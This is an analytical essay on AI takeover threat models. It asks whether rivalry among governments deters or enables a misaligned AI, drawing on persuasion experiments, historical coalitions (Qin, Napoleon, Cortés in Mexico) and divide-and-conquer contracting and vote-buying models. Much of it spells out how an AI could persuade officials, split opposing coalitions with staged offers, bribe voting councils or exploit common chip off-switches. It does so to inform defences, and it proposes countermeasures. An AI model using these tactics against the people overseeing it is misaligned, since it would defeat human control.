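Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts that courts will enforce. A bare promise not to switch an AI off would change little, because humans would still gain by breaking it. Trade makes peace more valuable. If it adds 3,000 to each side's payoff when neither attacks, peace is worth 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, and the game becomes an assurance game. Each side should then keep the peace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

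The main objection is that the gains from trade may not last, because an AI could outgrow its need for people just as it could outgrow a host state. The extra 3,000 would then shrink, and once it fell below 2,000, the AI would again do better by launching a surprise attack. By then it might have used its rights to acquire land, companies and political influence. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that humans still have some chance of defeating, so they do not claim to solve this problem for a far stronger system.

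Human rivalry is another difficulty for the model, which treats humanity as one player. One government might honour its contracts with an AI while another prepared to attack the AI. The AI might then distrust both, even though the first was sincere.

Rights could nevertheless strengthen the deterrent by giving an AI more to lose. With the values used earlier (100 for success, 60 for restraint and 0 for failure), an AI holds back if it thinks its chance of success is below 0.6. If rights make restraint worth 80, that threshold rises to 0.8. But if courts protect the AI after a failed attempt, so that failure is worth 40, the threshold is only about 0.67. Rights therefore restrain an AI best when it would lose them by trying to seize power. This also assumes that rights leave its chance of success roughly unchanged, which is doubtful if it can spend its earnings on lawyers, lobbyists and chips.

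People who make this case want to protect humans, and they could be right that a hasty attack would start an unnecessary war. They would clash with a government mainly over timing. A lawsuit that prevents an unjustified shutdown could also delay a necessary one, and the evidence might look the same in both cases. They are a small minority for now. In the Blue Rose survey, 72% of Americans opposed legal rights for AI, so an AI might doubt that any government would keep such a bargain after the next election.

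### How far an AI could enlarge these groups

An AI could try to persuade more people to support it, and AIs are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AIs still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did.

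The AIs' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made an AI write short, slow messages, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

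AIs could also get people to act. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would make it hard to build a lasting movement from single conversations, but an AI facing a vote on its shutdown might need public support for only a few days.

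The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation meant for the study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

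Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect of the covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users whose habits gave it more chances had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a full argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary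 one and were less willing to keep using it.

These results make it less likely that an AI could quietly win over a whole population. If it pushed harder, more people would notice, and that could provoke the opposition it was trying to avoid. The experiment was limited, though, because Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained, did not train it to be more persuasive, and studied a single issue on which few people have firm views. People might change their minds less easily about whether an AI should rule them.

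Open persuasion works better but needs willing listeners. If an AI had a full conversation with one voter in twenty, and each conversation had the same effect as in the experiment, national opinion would move by only about 1 point. The most willing listeners would be people who already liked the AI and asked it what was happening when they heard it might be shut down. An AI could therefore probably do more to turn sympathisers into activists than to convert opponents.

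### How large a faction would have to be

A small faction can be effective if its members hold the right offices. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block a treaty on AI. A single judge might be able to pause a shutdown while a court hears the arguments. But a president who already had the legal power to close a data centre would not need the Senate's approval, and 34 hostile senators could do little to stop the order.

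The way a government makes the decision therefore matters as much as the size of the faction. Suppose one official in ten secretly favours an AI, and supporters are spread at random. If five officials must all approve a shutdown, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them will block it. If any of the five can order it alone, the chance that all five are supporters and none orders it is one in 100,000. In practice supporters would cluster, because people hire and promote colleagues who agree with them, so the first figure is probably too high and the second too low. A government that let one official stop an AI would also have more false alarms.

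An AI would gain more by persuading those officials than by persuading the public. An official who asks an AI whether reports of its misalignment are credible has started the kind of long, open conversation in which AIs are most persuasive. Expertise offers only a little protection. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AIs' advantage over human persuaders was 7 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Governments could reduce this risk by forbidding officials to consult a suspect AI about its own case, but they would also need to know which of their advisers were consulting it.

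## Whether threatened states have united or joined the stronger side

No government has yet had to choose between fighting a misaligned AI and sheltering it, but states have faced rising human powers for almost three thousand years. Political scientists have counted how often states joined forces against these powers, and historians have counted how many of the coalitions broke up. Coalitions were common in some places and periods, and rare or useless in others.

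### Two studies that seem to disagree

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined whether great powers over the last five centuries tended to ally against the strongest among them, both on the European continent and in the wider system of naval and trading powers. Such coalitions were frequent in Europe. They were much rarer against the leading sea power, and the more it dominated, the fewer and smaller they became. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

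Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what each kind of power wants. A strong land power may seize its neighbours' territory, whereas a sea power mostly wants access to markets. Many governments would see an AI that sold its services abroad as more like a sea power, and on this evidence they would be more likely to join it than to resist it. Joining it might be a mistake, though, because Britain's naval supremacy left the other great powers in charge of their own countries and an AI takeover would not.

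*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests balance-of-power theory outside modern Europe. Its eight case studies run from Assyria in the ninth century BCE to East Asia around 1900, and include Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and the Americas from 1400 to 1800. The editors write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". If states reliably combined against any power that threatened to dominate them, power should usually have stayed divided. The group also published its results in a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

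The group counted a state as balancing only if it acted to check the power that might dominate the whole system, either by finding allies or by building its own strength. A state that sided with that power against a local rival counted as bandwagoning, whatever its reasons. In the 730s BCE, for example, Israel and Damascus attacked the small kingdom of Judah, and Judah's king paid Assyria to attack them. Walt might call this balancing, since Judah was resisting its most immediate threat, but under the group's rule it is bandwagoning because Assyria was the power that might dominate the system. Assyria destroyed both of Judah's enemies and kept Judah as a vassal.

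A government that sheltered an AI to resist the United States would raise the same problem. It would be balancing if the United States was more likely than the AI to become dominant, and bandwagoning if the AI was more likely to. The government might not know which it was doing until it was too late.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Levy and Thompson ask whether coalitions form, while Kaufman and colleagues also ask whether any state ends up dominant. Coalitions can form often and still lose. *The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2010) describes balancing as predominant in ancient China from the beginning, yet one state eventually conquered all the others. Levy and Thompson also limit their theory to Europe and perhaps some other self-contained continental systems.

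Europe also had outside help. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who observed that new powers from the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the European balance. Humans facing an AI active everywhere would have no such help, because there is no human power outside the world system.

Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the subject, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. It might still support a weaker version, which holds that rivalry pushes states towards balancing but doesn't predict that a balance will result. The weaker version still matters to an AI deciding whether to try to take power, because even a coalition that would probably lose makes an attempt riskier than no coalition would.

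Systems with only three major powers may be more predictable. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three little-known cases, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China, and argues that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. If an AI became a third power alongside the United States and China, this tendency would help humans only once the AI was the strongest of the three. Until then, the weaker country could ally with the AI against the stronger one.

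Even alliances of that kind can be fragile. One of the cases is China's Three Kingdoms period, when the two weaker kingdoms allied against the northern one, fought each other over a province, and allied again. Both eventually fell to the north.

### How coalitions fail

Resisting a common threat benefits every threatened state, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others (buck-passing) even when nobody doubts the danger. Suppose ten states would each gain 100 if an AI were stopped, and each state that joins the effort raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points but loses 10 by joining. A state's own expected gain from joining is only 5, so each stays out. If all ten joined, each would have an expected gain of 50 for the same loss of 10.

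Christensen and Snyder traced the choice partly to what leaders believed about war. Before 1914 European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, so they rushed to support allies whose defeat would have left them exposed. A quarrel in the Balkans then drew in one great power after another. In the 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and expected defenders to hold out for years, so letting another country fight first seemed safe until Germany defeated France in six weeks.

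Governments that expect a fast and destructive attack by an AI should thus be more willing to act together than governments that expect its developer to contain it, even if their expectations are wrong. American assurances that a suspect system was under control might calm the public and persuade other countries that they could leave the problem to the Americans.

Domestic division can stop a state from responding to a threat even when it can't rely on another state to do so. Schweller calls this underbalancing and blames it on disagreement among leaders about the threat, rivalry between them, a divided society, and a government too weak to demand sacrifices. France in the 1930s had all these problems. The left and right distrusted each other so deeply that some conservatives were said to prefer Hitler to Léon Blum, the socialist prime minister.

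Kaufman and colleagues describe a related obstacle. States could often have copied the military and administrative reforms that made a rival strong, but powerful people at home resisted because they would have lost their privileges. Restrictions on AI would similarly impose large, immediate costs on the companies that own data centres, while the benefits would be spread across everyone. Those companies would put up less resistance to building more AI, but doing so could leave a country dependent on another system it could not trust.

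The rising power may also break up the coalition against it. Timothy Crawford, who has studied wedge strategies in great-power politics, finds that concessions to one opponent generally work better than threats, because threats tend to push opponents together. In 1939 Hitler offered Stalin eastern Poland and influence over the Baltic region, which Britain and France could not easily match because the territory belonged to other countries. An AI might have a similar advantage if it could promise a government something that the AI's rivals were unwilling to give.

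Such offers can backfire. In January 1917 Germany secretly proposed an alliance to Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, and offered to help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Mexico did not accept. British codebreakers deciphered the message, and its publication helped turn American opinion in favour of war. An AI that approached dozens of governments would risk exposure by each of them, and a recording of one private offer could unite its opponents more than months of argument over test results.

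### Why China fell to Qin and Europe did not fall to Napoleon

Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compared the Chinese states of 656–221 BCE with the European states of 1495–1815. Both groups fought constantly and made and broke alliances, but China ended as one empire and Europe stayed divided. Hui argues that two forces normally protect weaker states. Other states ally against the conqueror, and conquest takes more soldiers and money as it spreads. A clever conqueror can overcome both by splitting the opposing alliance with promises, bribes and deceit, and by reforming its own government so that each conquest supplies more soldiers and taxes than holding the territory requires.

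Qin was a state on the western edge of the Chinese world. In the 350s BCE its minister Shang Yang began to reorganise it for war, rewarding farmers who grew more grain and soldiers who took enemy heads. Its six main rivals saw the danger, and an alliance of five states attacked it in 318 BCE without success. Five years later, according to the ancient historian Sima Qian, a Qin envoy promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was roughly 400 metres) if he would abandon his alliance with the state of Qi. The king did so, and the envoy then told him that he had promised only six *li*.

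Qin's rivals also disagreed about whom to fear. In 286 BCE Qi annexed a smaller neighbour, and two years later an alliance that included Qin invaded Qi and ruined it as a great power. Kaufman and colleagues describe the general danger that, when several states might come to dominate, a coalition against one can help another do so.

Some coalitions against Qin succeeded. Chu and Wei rescued the capital of Zhao in 257 BCE, and an army from five states under a prince of Wei drove Qin back ten years later. The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) credits Qin's eventual success partly to its relentless efforts to divide such alliances. In Sima Qian's account, Qin agents spent a fortune spreading rumours that the prince wanted the throne, until the king of Wei removed him from command.

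Between 230 and 221 BCE Qin conquered all six of its rivals, one after another. Qi, which fell last, had sent the others no help because its chief minister, who was taking Qin's money, advised against it. The order in which the states fell is not in doubt, but some of these stories may exaggerate Qin's dishonesty, since Sima Qian recorded them more than a century later under the dynasty that had replaced Qin.

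Hui points out a positive feedback in such contests, in which each state that gives in makes the conqueror stronger and resistance less attractive to the next state. An AI that gained control of its hosts' chips and factories could benefit from the same feedback.

For a time, Napoleon seemed to be following the same path. Austria, Prussia and Russia each fought him, lost, and made peace on his terms, and in 1812 Austria and Prussia supplied troops for his invasion of Russia. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo concluded in 1996 that Europe had not really balanced against him until that invasion failed.

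Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, objects that this account begins too late. Whiteneck treats the wars of 1792–1815 as a single struggle, in which Britain led five coalitions against France, and argues that many states sided with France only after threats or military defeat. Because these states were not choosing freely, their behaviour is weak evidence that states like to join the stronger side. This is a good defence of balancing theory, but it is less reassuring about AI, because an AI could use a frightened government's data centres just as well as a willing one's.

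The coalition that finally defeated Napoleon had advantages that Qin's enemies lacked. He had lost most of an army of around 600,000 in Russia, which made it safer to desert him. Britain could borrow more easily than any rival, and it used the money to pay its allies. Napoleon had humiliated Austria and Prussia but not abolished them, so they still had armies to bring to the other side.

The allies also learned from earlier failures. In March 1814, five months after beating Napoleon at Leipzig, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Chaumont that each would keep 150,000 men in the war and none would make a separate peace. This ruled out the kind of private bargains Qin had relied on. It took the allies more than twenty years and several lost wars to reach this agreement, and they could do so only because they had survived their defeats by Napoleon.

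### The conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannons and little more than a dozen horses. The Aztec empire had several million people. It was an alliance of cities dominated by the island capital of Tenochtitlan. The empire collected tribute from a large number of subject towns, many of which hated it.

Tlaxcala, an independent state east of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fought the Aztecs for decades, and they had cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. Its soldiers attacked the Spaniards in September 1519 and nearly wore them down, but its leaders then allied with the Spaniards. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November with several thousand Tlaxcalans. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him.

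The arrangement collapsed the next summer. The people of the city rose up, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses. The survivors reached Tlaxcala exhausted and mostly wounded. The Tlaxcalans could have killed them, and Aztec envoys came to propose it. One commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. Tlaxcalans later said that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring towns.

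Over the following months more towns joined the revolt, but Kokotajlo notes that many city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and others joined Cortés and then left him. In Texcoco, the empire's second city, princes who had quarrelled over the throne took different sides. Smallpox arrived during 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for less than three months.

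The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, and the city fell on 13 August. Kokotajlo puts the attackers at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The Spanish figure is close, as Cortés reported 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. The figure for the allies is rough because nobody made a reliable count, but even at its lower end they made up almost 99% of the army. Kokotajlo's upper figure of 300,000 Aztec warriors is harder to believe for a city of little more than 200,000 people, unless it includes large forces from elsewhere.

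The Spanish later broke their promises to their allies, though Tlaxcala, which had the best bargaining position, did better than most. It kept its native government and many of its lands, and its people largely escaped the system that assigned other towns' labour to individual conquistadors. But it lost its independence to the Spanish Crown, soon had to pay tribute in maize, and lost most of its population to epidemics.

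### The dispute over what the conquests show

Kokotajlo also discusses two cases besides Mexico. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, took him hostage when they met, and later governed through a puppet ruler, Manco Inca. Manco rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. Earlier in the century, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and his enemies also had gunpowder and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

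All three men depended on local allies, and their own sides were divided. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought one another. They still won, so rivalry among AIs might not save humans either. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only a modest lead in technology and little knowledge of the place.

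To separate the effects of weapons and skill, Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. They would probably not have conquered Mexico, so the Spaniards must have had some other advantage. Kokotajlo's guess is that they were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised in earlier conquests, such as that of the Canary Islands. Another explanation is that the Spaniards were outsiders with no part in local feuds, so towns that would never have followed a Tlaxcalan general might have followed them. An AI with no nationality could have the same appeal.

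Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first accepted this and limited the lesson to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He replied in part that neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. That is a fair point, but Albuquerque only wanted to hold ports, not rule the empires behind them. In Mexico, smallpox killed people on both sides, but it also killed an emperor while the Aztecs were trying to rebuild their alliances, when losing a leader could do the most damage.

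The historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest of Mexico looks like a Spanish achievement mainly because Spaniards wrote the best-known accounts. The Tlaxcalans and other allies had their own war aims, supplied almost all the soldiers, and often decided where to fight. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues more generally that Europeans of this period had no decisive military superiority. They relied on local partners, and in Asia they established themselves at sea largely because the great land empires cared little about controlling it.

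These arguments weaken the idea that a few Spaniards outwitted millions of people, but they do less to weaken the warning about AI. If the Tlaxcalans were shrewd and had sensible aims, then a government that cares more about its old enemy than about a newcomer could help the newcomer into power without being foolish or deceived.

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures is less convincing. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The conquistadors succeeded often enough to be worrying, but these cases suggest that their success depended on finding a centralised empire with resentful neighbours or subjects. Scattered peoples with no capital to seize were often much harder to conquer.

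### How well the comparison fits AI

The most obvious difference between an AI and Cortés's Spaniards is that an AI runs on machines that people own. The Spaniards could live anywhere that had food, and their allies had no switch to stop them. But Cortés depended on his allies too. They fed his men, and Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers of his 13 boats over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. In the summer of 1520 they could have quickly ended the expedition, but they chose not to because they still had a use for him.

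The Spaniards escaped this dependence as ships brought more soldiers, horses and settlers from across the ocean. For an AI, the equivalent would be a supply of chips and robots that its hosts did not control. As long as other governments controlled chip production, an AI with one or two hosts could still do great damage, but it would find it much harder to stop depending on those hosts.

An AI takeover would threaten everyone at once, which should make people harder to divide, but only if they can see that they share the danger. Spanish rule turned out to threaten every people in Mexico, and the Tlaxcalans had no way to foresee this. They knew the Aztecs as long-standing enemies and the Spaniards as a few hundred useful strangers.

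People today have more warning than the Tlaxcalans or the Incas did. News of what Spain had done in the Caribbean had not prepared the Tlaxcalans, and the Incas seem to have known nothing of the fall of Mexico 11 years earlier. A government that received an offer from an AI could read about both cases and would probably demand stronger guarantees than Tlaxcala did. But the AI could study the same history and make its offer look less suspicious.

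States have sometimes sided with a rising power even when they knew roughly what it could do. By 1790 Indian rulers had watched the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, take control of Bengal. The Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad still joined it in a war against Mysore, a neighbour they both feared, whose armies were closer than the Company's. Within thirty years the Company had defeated the Marathas too, and the Nizam kept his throne only as a dependent ally.

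A rising power does not always look like a conqueror. The Company collected debts, hired out soldiers and signed treaties, so each step could seem like ordinary business. An AI that gained influence by being useful would resemble the Company more than Cortés.

### When states have balanced successfully

Threatened states have united most reliably against a neighbour that had a large army and clearly wanted more land. They might also unite against an AI that openly seized infrastructure, but probably not against one that traded, gave advice and left governments in office.

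The members of a successful coalition also have to agree on the main enemy for long enough to beat it. Qin's rivals turned on Qi, and the Tlaxcalans fought the Aztecs. Both coalitions defeated their target, but this helped a more dangerous power, Qin in the first case and Spain in the second. The same could happen if countries that had united to limit American dominance accepted an AI's help, even if every one of them would otherwise have opposed that AI.

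Britain could hold its coalitions together because it had wealth to share and, unlike France, did not threaten its allies' territory. The United States has the wealth to support a coalition against an AI, but some of the governments it would need consider the United States a greater threat than the AI. A ban on separate deals, like the one at Chaumont, might be easier to arrange because governments could agree to it before any AI had made them an offer.

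None of these cases closely matches an AI that runs on computers that people own. Mercenaries and slave soldiers might be better tests, because the states they served fed, paid and armed them. Milan hired the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza in 1447, and by 1450 he had changed sides, besieged the city and made himself its duke. In Egypt, the Mamluks, soldiers the sultans had bought as slaves, took the throne in 1250. But many other rulers employed such troops for generations without losing power.

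Comparing the two groups could show whether rulers restrained armed dependants by controlling their pay and supplies, or were safe only when they also had other troops to call on. Kaufman and colleagues' method of tracing both the response and the outcome would suit such a study well. The study would need to include mercenaries who never rebelled, because historians have written far more about those who did.

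## How many actors must act for the deterrent to hold

Some ways of stopping an AI would need many governments and companies to act, just as Napoleon's enemies needed several armies in the field at once. For others, one government or company would be enough. Rivalry among them usually weakens the deterrent when many must act, but can strengthen it when one is enough.

### Weakest-link and best-shot tasks

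Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a shared benefit add up, like donations to a lifeboat fund. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. In a weakest-link task, the smallest contribution determines the result. If each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, everyone floods when water comes over the lowest stretch. In a best-shot task, only the largest contribution matters, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit saves the city.

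Suppose ten governments and companies could resist an AI, and each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that their opposition succeeds.

| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must act | under 0.1% | 3% | 35% |
| Eight are enough | 0.2% | 38% | 93% |
| Any one is enough | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single world government that would resist with probability *q* = 0.9 has a 90% chance of success. Dividing its power among ten actors, each equally likely to resist, lowers that chance to 35% if all ten must act and raises it to almost 100% if any one is enough. If eight are enough, division raises the chance slightly when *q* is 0.9 but lowers it from 70% to 38% when *q* is 0.7.

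These chances can go into the inequality from the first section. Suppose eight actors are enough, success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and restraint 0.4, and the AI succeeds whenever the opposition fails. The AI then holds back as long as its chance of success is below 40%. That chance is 7% when *q* is 0.9, so the AI holds back, and 62% when *q* is 0.7, so it acts. The change comes at a *q* of about 0.77, so a modest loss of resolve across the whole group can end the deterrent. Deterring the AI would require a *q* above 0.95 if all ten had to act, but only about 0.09 if any one was enough.

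Best-shot opposition has a drawback, because any one of the ten could also attack an AI that had done nothing wrong. If each had a 3% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attack would be 26%. An AI that expected to lose everything in such an attack would value restraint at about 0.3 instead of 0.4, and would be more willing to abandon it.

### How the task affects each actor's effort

The table holds *q* fixed, but people may try harder at one kind of task than at another. Hirshleifer argued that free-riding is milder in weakest-link tasks, where nobody can make up for a missing contribution, and worse in best-shot tasks, where someone else may do the job. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) strongly confirmed this. Hirshleifer also thought this pattern explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour,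 since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty.

This is encouraging for tasks that need everyone, but only while the actors trust one another. Suppose each of the ten gains 100 if the AI is stopped and loses 10 by resisting. If all ten must act, one actor's effort matters only when the other nine also act. An actor that thinks each of the others will act with probability *q* = 0.9 sees a 39% chance that all nine will, so resisting brings an expected gain of 39 for a loss of 10. At *q* = 0.7, the chance is only 4%, and the expected gain of 4 is smaller than the loss. A willing government may therefore give up because it doubts the others.

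If one actor is enough, each actor's effort matters only when nobody else acts, so each has a reason to wait. In the stable outcome where all ten behave alike, each acts about 23% of the time, and the chance that at least one acts is 92%. The chance is this high because an actor loses little by resisting. If resisting meant a loss of 60, as bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might, a lone government would still do it for a gain of 100. The chance that at least one government acted would be 64% with two able to act, and 43% with ten. More potential rescuers therefore help most when acting means only a small loss, or when one of them has its own reason to act. Rivalry can be such a reason, since a government may be glad to damage its competitor's best AI anyway.

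### When actors fail together

The ten actors would probably not decide independently. If they always decided alike, the chance of success would be *q* for any type of task. When one actor is enough and *q* is 0.3, this would cut the chance from 97% to 30%. When all ten are needed and *q* is 0.9, it would raise the chance from 35% to 90%. Shared beliefs and habits therefore help when everyone must act, but they are dangerous when success depends on someone noticing what the others have missed.

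A long period without trouble can cause many actors to fail together. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which many people trust because it has not failed yet. If ten governments had each used capable AI for years without harm, they might all dismiss the same warning.

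A common supplier creates a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google designs about three-quarters of its own AI computing power, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. If regulators required a remote off-switch in every Nvidia chip and an AI found a flaw in the switch, most of the large owners would lose it at the same time. Google would keep control of most of its capacity only if its own design did not share the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from the same few cloud companies, so a single cloud company that hesitated could delay a shutdown at both.

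One persuasive story could also affect every actor. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI's innocent explanation for alarming test results becomes widely believed. If it does, each actor resists with probability 0.45, and otherwise with probability 0.95. The average probability is still 0.9. If eight actors are enough, the opposition succeeds 89% of the time, slightly less than the 93% for independent actors.

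But an AI that follows the news could wait to see whether the story had caught on. If it had, the opposition's chance of success would be about 3%, and an AI that had held back until then would act. An estimate of the opposition's average chance of success could therefore be much too reassuring, especially if the AI helped to spread the story.

### How a few early defections can break a coalition

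An AI could also offer governments deals, and it might not have to pay each one what its resistance was worth. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies a principal who makes separate deals with several parties when each deal affects the other parties. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) explains the principal's strategy using two agents. Each agent gets *c* by staying out of the principal's project, and gains *w* from joining if the other joins too.

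The principal could offer each agent *c* − *w*, but an agent would accept only if it expected the other to accept, and both might stay out. To be certain of getting both, the principal can use a strategy economists call divide and conquer. The principal offers the full *c* to one agent, which then joins regardless of what the other does. The second agent knows this, so it will join for *c* − *w*. With more agents, each needs a smaller offer than the one before.

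An AI could use the same strategy against the ten actors if eight are needed to stop it. Suppose all ten are governments, and each one that refuses the AI's offer resists with probability 0.9. Stopping the AI is worth 100 to each government, but one that accepts gets only what the AI pays it. If no government has accepted, the opposition succeeds 93% of the time, so refusing is worth 93. After one accepts, at least eight of the remaining nine must act, and refusing is worth 77. After a second accepts, all eight that remain must act, and refusing is worth 43. After a third accepts, the opposition cannot succeed, and refusing is worth nothing.

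The AI can therefore win over the first government by offering about 93, the second with 77 and the third with 43. The other seven will accept almost anything, since their resistance has become pointless. The AI's offers to all ten total about 213, although together the governments gave up positions worth 930. The AI might not need the third government, because two acceptances raise its chance of success from 7% to 57%, well above the 40% at which it would act.

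A coalition that can lose members and still stop the AI is much harder to buy. If six of the ten governments were enough to stop it, the AI would have to buy five defections to make resistance impossible, at a total cost of about 433. The first governments to defect would also demand more, because their defection alone would hardly weaken the rest.

The order of the offers matters when some governments are more important than others. Bernstein and Winter show that the principal should favour an agent whose participation matters more to the others than theirs matters to it. In their example of shopping malls, large stores that attract customers to the whole mall occupy over 58% of the space on average but pay only 10% of the rent.

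Suppose a large state and its small neighbour would each demand 60 to accept an AI's offer if the other refused. If the large state accepts, the neighbour's demand falls by 40, but if the neighbour accepts, the large state's demand falls by only 5. The AI would pay 60 + 20 = 80 if it approached the large state first and 60 + 55 = 115 if it approached the neighbour first. It would therefore have reason to make its best offer to a regional power and expect smaller countries to follow for less.

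Consulting one another before replying might not protect governments. *Contracts and Externalities* models an unwelcome principal facing agents who always coordinate. The principal still makes good offers to several of them at once, then approaches the rest one by one, when fewer free agents remain and holding out is worth less.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested related offers in an experiment on contracts that a seller uses to shut out a competitor. Letting the buyers talk made the seller less likely to succeed if it had to make them all the same offer, but more likely to succeed if it could offer them different terms. In the second case, the seller also made more divide-and-conquer offers when the buyers could talk. Governments facing an AI may behave differently from buyers in an experiment, but the result suggests that a hotline between capitals may do little good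 without a rule against special deals. In the example with ten governments, an AI that had to offer everyone the same terms would have to pay each of them 93 to be sure of success. If it offered less, all ten could refuse and none would regret it.

The AI would also have to decide how openly to make its offers. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers cannot work in private if an agent that receives a surprising offer does not revise its beliefs about the others' offers. Landeo and Spier likewise found that secrecy made it harder for the seller to shut out its competitor. To win a third defection with a small offer, the AI has to convince the third government that two others have already accepted. But publishing those deals would warn the rest of the coalition and perhaps give it time to offer the first two governments something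 better.

If governments decide together by voting, they face another weakness. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2000) imagines a property developer who wants three neighbours to approve a project that would harm all of them. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than full compensation, but only if that neighbour's yes vote is decisive. Each neighbour reasons that a yes vote either brings a profit or makes no difference. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays nothing.

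An AI could make the same promise to a council of governments voting on whether to keep it running. The promise fails if the members do not believe it, and a misaligned AI would have trouble being believed. Dal Bó finds that binding agreements among the members also weaken the promise, though informal ones do not. Requiring a unanimous vote to keep the AI running would also help, because every yes vote would then be decisive and the AI would have to pay for all of them.

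Making the council larger could make it cheaper to bribe. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that larger committees are cheaper to capture, and that the cheapest method is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority, whose members accept because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. Requiring a larger majority makes capture more expensive if the members are also diverse, so a council that admitted more countries would do well to raise its voting threshold for releasing a suspect AI.

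### What different ways of stopping an AI require

Disabling one data centre is close to a best-shot task, because the owner, the electricity company or the government could each do it alone. If they all refuse, a foreign state might sabotage the data centre, as in the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But the risk of retaliation might lead each capable state to wait for another to act.

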